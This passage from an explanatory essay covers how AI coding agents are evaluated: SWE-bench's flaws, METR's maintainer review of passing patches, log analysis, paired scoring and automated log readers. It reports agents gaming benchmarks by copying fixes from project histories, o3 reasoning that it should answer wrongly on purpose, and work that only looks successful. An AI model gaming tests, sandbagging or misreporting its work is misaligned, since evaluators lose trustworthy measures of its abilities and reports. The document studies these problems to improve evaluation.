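Results from the quality-control tasks suggest that the answer may vary between models. Peng and colleagues reran the tasks with an instruction that a justified early stop counted as finishing the job. GPT-6 Astra then made the right choice at 79% of failed checks, up from 23%, but it continued when it should only 67% of the time, down from 82%. DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23% on failed checks. Pressure to finish seems to explain much of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour but almost none of DeepSeek-v4-pro's. The experiment measured which analyses the agents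 ran, not how honestly they described them, so it would be worth repeating with the honesty of the reports as the outcome.

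## Agent-written patches judged by tests, maintainers and logs

A developer who doubts an agent's report can run the code instead. AI companies measure their agents in a similar way, by giving them programming tasks, running tests on the results, and publishing the share of tasks that pass. A confident summary doesn't affect the test results, but tests miss problems that a person reading the code would see.

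### How SWE-bench works

The best-known of these measures, SWE-bench, dates from 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each begins with a real issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers later fixed. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

A patch succeeds if it passes all the hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The rest already pass and should still pass afterward, which guards against a patch that solves one problem by causing another. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks in 2024 and kept 500 that seemed fair. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements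 of new models.

### What maintainers would have merged

In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch into the code, which is called merging it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Whitfill and colleagues asked four active maintainers to judge 296 AI patches. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), and the patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing who had written each one.

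The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had once merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that rate as a measure of how much maintainers' judgements vary, and divides the models' results by it.

| Average over five models | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | about 58% | about 23% |
| After dividing by the human result | about 58% | about 33% |

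METR published only the gaps (35 points and 24 points), and the percentages in the table are derived from them. They imply that maintainers accepted about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests, or just under six in ten after the adjustment. METR summarizes the adjusted figure as roughly half of the patches not being mergeable.

Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue, and some broke other code. Others worked but were poorly written, for example long-winded or out of line with the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more patches passed the tests than before, but maintainers also found more that had failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was worse than Anthropic's models'.

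The comparison with human patches isn't equal. Each model had a single attempt, whereas the human patches had already been through the usual revision in response to maintainers' comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have made the human result too high. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

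It isn't clear whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster, but when METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a margin of error far larger than that. All five models are also more than a year old. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal program's code library, estimates that AI is involved in 80% of the patches he receives. He writes that over the past year AI fixes have gone from wrong or superficial to roughly right.

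### Which inferences a pass supports

Kane's chain of inferences, which showed where Ines's polished essay misled a marker, applies to a test result too:

| Step | Conclusion from a pass | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From performance to score | The patch fixes the issue | The tests check too little |
| From score to general ability | The agent could fix other issues like it | The agent had already seen the answer |
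| From general ability to real-world ability | The agent's patches are useful to a project | Maintainers reject them for other reasons |
| To a decision | A company can let the agent work alone | The agent does damage along the way |

Passing the tests is good evidence only for a narrow version of the first conclusion, that the patch does what these particular tests check. METR's study shows how much can go wrong at the third step, and it also found many patches that failed at the first.

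A failed test can also mislead. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59%). One test loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up about one in six of the whole set, and the tasks OpenAI didn't audit may also have flaws.

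METR's result assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 27 issues and found one exception, but a sample that small can't rule out a much higher rate of exceptions. If the tests wrongly failed many sound patches, the true gap would be smaller than METR reported.

The second step is also weak. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the human fixes or task descriptions from memory, because the projects are public and models learn from public code. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new tasks were broken too.

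### Merged patches that don't work

Maintainers miss problems too, so their decision to merge a patch is not a reliable measure of its quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at patches by coding agents that were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 merged patches that the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 produced no significant gain or made things worse. Agents often add a test to prove that a fix works, but in 17 of 28 cases the added tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show that the fix worked.

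*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent patches and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human patches in the same projects. The patches that needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when maintainers merged them. The best warning sign was the number of separate rounds of changes a patch had taken.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has tried to write down maintainers' standards. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues describe 150 tasks that maintainers built from their own projects. Each task has a list of conditions a maintainer would insist on, and a patch that breaks any of them scores zero. The conditions include limits on which files the patch may touch. Some tasks also run the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. That check would have caught the empty tests in *Merged, Not Measured*.

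In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 52% on the full set and 13% on the 50 hardest tasks. Stronger models have come out since. The conditions for passing can be strict. On one task, Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning message through a new function and the remaining lines through the old one. The program behaves correctly, but the patch fails because a later change to the new function would split the messages. A maintainer would probably have asked for a small correction and then merged the patch.

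### Reading the log behind a score

A score also doesn't show how the agent got its result. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators have to read the log to find out. They describe a chain of inferences much like Kane's, from score to capability to real-world usefulness to safe deployment, and they collect cases where logs showed that one of these inferences failed.

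| Test | What the logs showed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench) | Agents looked up the future fix in the project's history | Too high |
| Hacking puzzles | Agents found the answers in online blogs | Too high |
| Reproducing research results (CORE-Bench) | The grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers | Too low, by 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| METR's software tasks (HCAST) | The scoring had a bug | Too low, by 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
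| Science questions | o3 reasoned that it should answer wrongly on purpose | Too low |

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Kirgis and colleagues' own case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent must follow a written policy while dealing with simulated airline customers. The score is the chance that the agent gets a task right five times out of five. The researchers read the logs and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had mistakes in the database or the grading. Removing those tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

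Those two averages imply that agents scored under 2% on the flawed half, so removing it was bound to double the score. The researchers had also started their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and a task can be both flawed and hard. Still, a team at Amazon had independently found problems in 20 of the same 25 tasks.

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the logs showed that customers who pushed for an exception persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often.

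curl's maintainers take roughly the view that a real security flaw matters however the reporter found it. An evaluator also needs to know how an agent succeeded, because the aim is to predict what the agent will do next time. A fix copied from a project's history doesn't help predict whether the agent can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even careful designers can't remove all such shortcuts in advance, because nobody can foresee every one a capable agent will find. The short life of SWE-Bench Pro supports their argument.

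### Scoring the same work twice

Paired scoring measures how much of an agent's work only looks successful. Evaluators score every task twice. The quick scorer relies on what a hurried user would see, such as the agent's summary and the tests it chose to show. The robust scorer relies on evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as new tests, a search of the log or a maintainer's review. Here are invented results for two agents on 100 tasks:

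| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both scorers | 55 | 68 |
| Passes only the quick scorer | 30 | 4 |
| Passes only the robust scorer | 5 | 8 |
| Fails both | 10 | 20 |
| Quick score | 85 | 72 |
| Robust score | 60 | 76 |
| Gap | 25 | −4 |

Q does more sound work than P, although a hurried user would prefer P because it appears to succeed more often. Of P's 85 apparent successes, 30 (35%) are actually failures, compared with 4 of Q's 72 (6%).

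P's 25-point gap understates the problem. Thirty of its results looked successful but weren't, and the gap is smaller because five others succeeded but looked like failures. In those five, P may have done the job but mentioned a doubt that made the user distrust the result. Evaluators should therefore publish all four counts, one for each combination of apparent and actual success.

The robust scorer also makes mistakes. Suppose it rejects a tenth of sound solutions, a rate evaluators can measure by giving it work they know is good. P's 60 robust passes would then represent about 67 sound solutions, so up to seven of the 30 suspicious results could be the scorer's errors. METR made the same kind of correction when it divided by 68%.

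*SWE-Gate* (2026) uses one set of tests to check whether a patch works and another to check requirements that reviewers had raised, such as staying compatible with older code. Many patches passed the first set and failed the second. This gap doesn't show why an agent's work fell short, since misunderstanding the task and faking the result would widen it equally.

### How far to trust automated log readers

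Most evaluators can't read every log, so they use software or another AI model. Kirgis and colleagues gave two models the τ-Bench logs and compared the models' findings with their own. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 flawed tasks, but it also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged 9. Models like these are useful for listing possibly flawed tasks for a person to check.

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), by Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, tests simpler software that applies fixed rules. The researchers had agents solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong answer 15% of the time, without warning them. One rule, meant to detect whether an agent had checked the calculator, counted any repeated calculation as a check.

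One of the researchers compared its verdicts with the logs in 81 cases, and they agreed in 67 of them (83%). That sounds good until one notices that the agents had really checked in only 6 cases. Software that always answered "no check" would have agreed 93% of the time. The usual correction for this is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

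Agreement corrected for chance is (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or about 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The software found four of the six real checks but also counted twelve that weren't real, often because an agent was stuck in a loop.

The software also missed a common kind of recovery. In one log the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 without comment. Opus 4.8 quietly replaced wrong values like this in 57% of the cases where the software could tell what had happened. The software correctly recorded that the agent hadn't repeated the calculation, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent trusted the calculator.

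The researchers wrote their own rules, and other software may do better. But when two people labelled 40 logs without seeing the software's labels, their agreement with each other was no higher than the software's agreement with the researcher (κ = 0.29 in both cases). "Checked its work" may be too vague for anyone to judge reliably from a log.

Readers do better when they can examine the work as well as the log. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), by Fei, Liu and colleagues, describes an AI judge for agents that carry out whole research projects. The judge can run the agent's code and open its data files, so it can detect reported results that the code doesn't produce. It must also support each criticism with specific evidence, such as a line number or an exact value. On 50 projects that experts had labelled, it agreed with them at a κ of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that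 read only the transcript, once. The experts agreed with each other at 0.85, but only after five rounds of refining the categories.

OpenAI used similar agents to audit SWE-Bench Pro. The agents could run the tests and inspect the project's files, and a researcher made the final decision. Through this process, OpenAI judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem more than twice as often. Such tests let bad patches pass, so the agents were weakest at spotting inflated scores.

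### The cost of reading, and the question of intent

Fei and colleagues' agents made 73,000 tool calls in 800 projects. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take a person about 200 hours, and ten seconds is rarely enough to understand a call. FrontierCode's maintainers do their work in advance, putting more than 40 hours into each task, or over 6,000 hours for the full set.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that log analysis is expensive, because a single log can run to a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a judge may have to read it several times. They argue that evaluators still learn more from reading a few logs closely than from paying for extra test runs. They also suggest matching the effort to the question. Someone looking for rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a database, can tolerate false alarms and check each by hand, as long as the search misses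 very little. Estimating how often agents take shortcuts requires limiting both false alarms and misses.

Logs can also give a misleading picture of the cause of a failure. In one of Adeniji and colleagues' tests, the model gpt-oss-20b appeared to score 52%, but it scored 97% on runs where the server handled its requests properly.

Even a complete log may not show an agent's intent. If a calculator wrongly returns 5 and the agent uses 6, the agent may have noticed the mistake, or it may have worked out the sum itself and ignored the calculator. In a chemistry task, agents often skipped a faulty search tool and went straight to the next step with a molecule's name. This looks like caution in a log, but the agents may not have known the tool was faulty.

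An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows whether an error was deliberate, as when o3 wrote that it should answer wrongly on purpose. But some companies withhold their models' reasoning, and what a model writes may not match what drives its behaviour.

### Whose ability a result shows

A SWE-bench score measures a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which better scaffolds raised leading models' performance by as much as 20%. The result is even harder to attribute when a person also contributes.

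Suppose a developer alone can fix 60 of 100 issues, an agent alone can fix 50, and together they fix 70. The agent adds 10 to the developer's total, and the developer adds 20 to the agent's, so these figures don't give a single way to divide the 70 between them. An employer deciding whether to buy the agent needs the first figure, and one deciding whether to hire the developer needs the second. Employers can't work out either figure from the joint result alone, which is why Anthropic could no longer use its original hiring test.

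GitHub records have the same problem. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counted 33,596 patches by five coding agents, and its figures imply that projects merged 71% of them, far above the four in ten in METR's study. The rate ranged from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. But people decide which tasks to give each agent and can correct or discard its work before submitting it, so these rates partly reflect their choices and corrections.

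*Who Finishes the Job?* found that 70% of the later fixes to agents' patches came from the agent that wrote the original patch. The records show which agent wrote the fix but may not show who noticed the fault and asked for the repair.

Vanderose (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* that contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of the patches that maintainers had marked as slop. Some of the marked patches may not have involved AI, since one recorded reason for the label was "looks AI to me".

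Reviewers say they care less about AI use than about whether a person takes responsibility for the patch. Roy and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Respondents wanted a patch with a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code later. For newcomers, they gave more weight to how the person took part in the review than to reputation alone, a gentler standard than Ghostty's vouching system.

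Contributors can fake engagement with a code review. De Icaza describes people who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces, without looking into the problem. A record of the contributor's conversation with the agent would show this. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), Baltes and colleagues reviewed 50 documents about the future of code review and found several proposals to move reviews into such records. Only one organisation, Zed, reported using a replacement of this kind.
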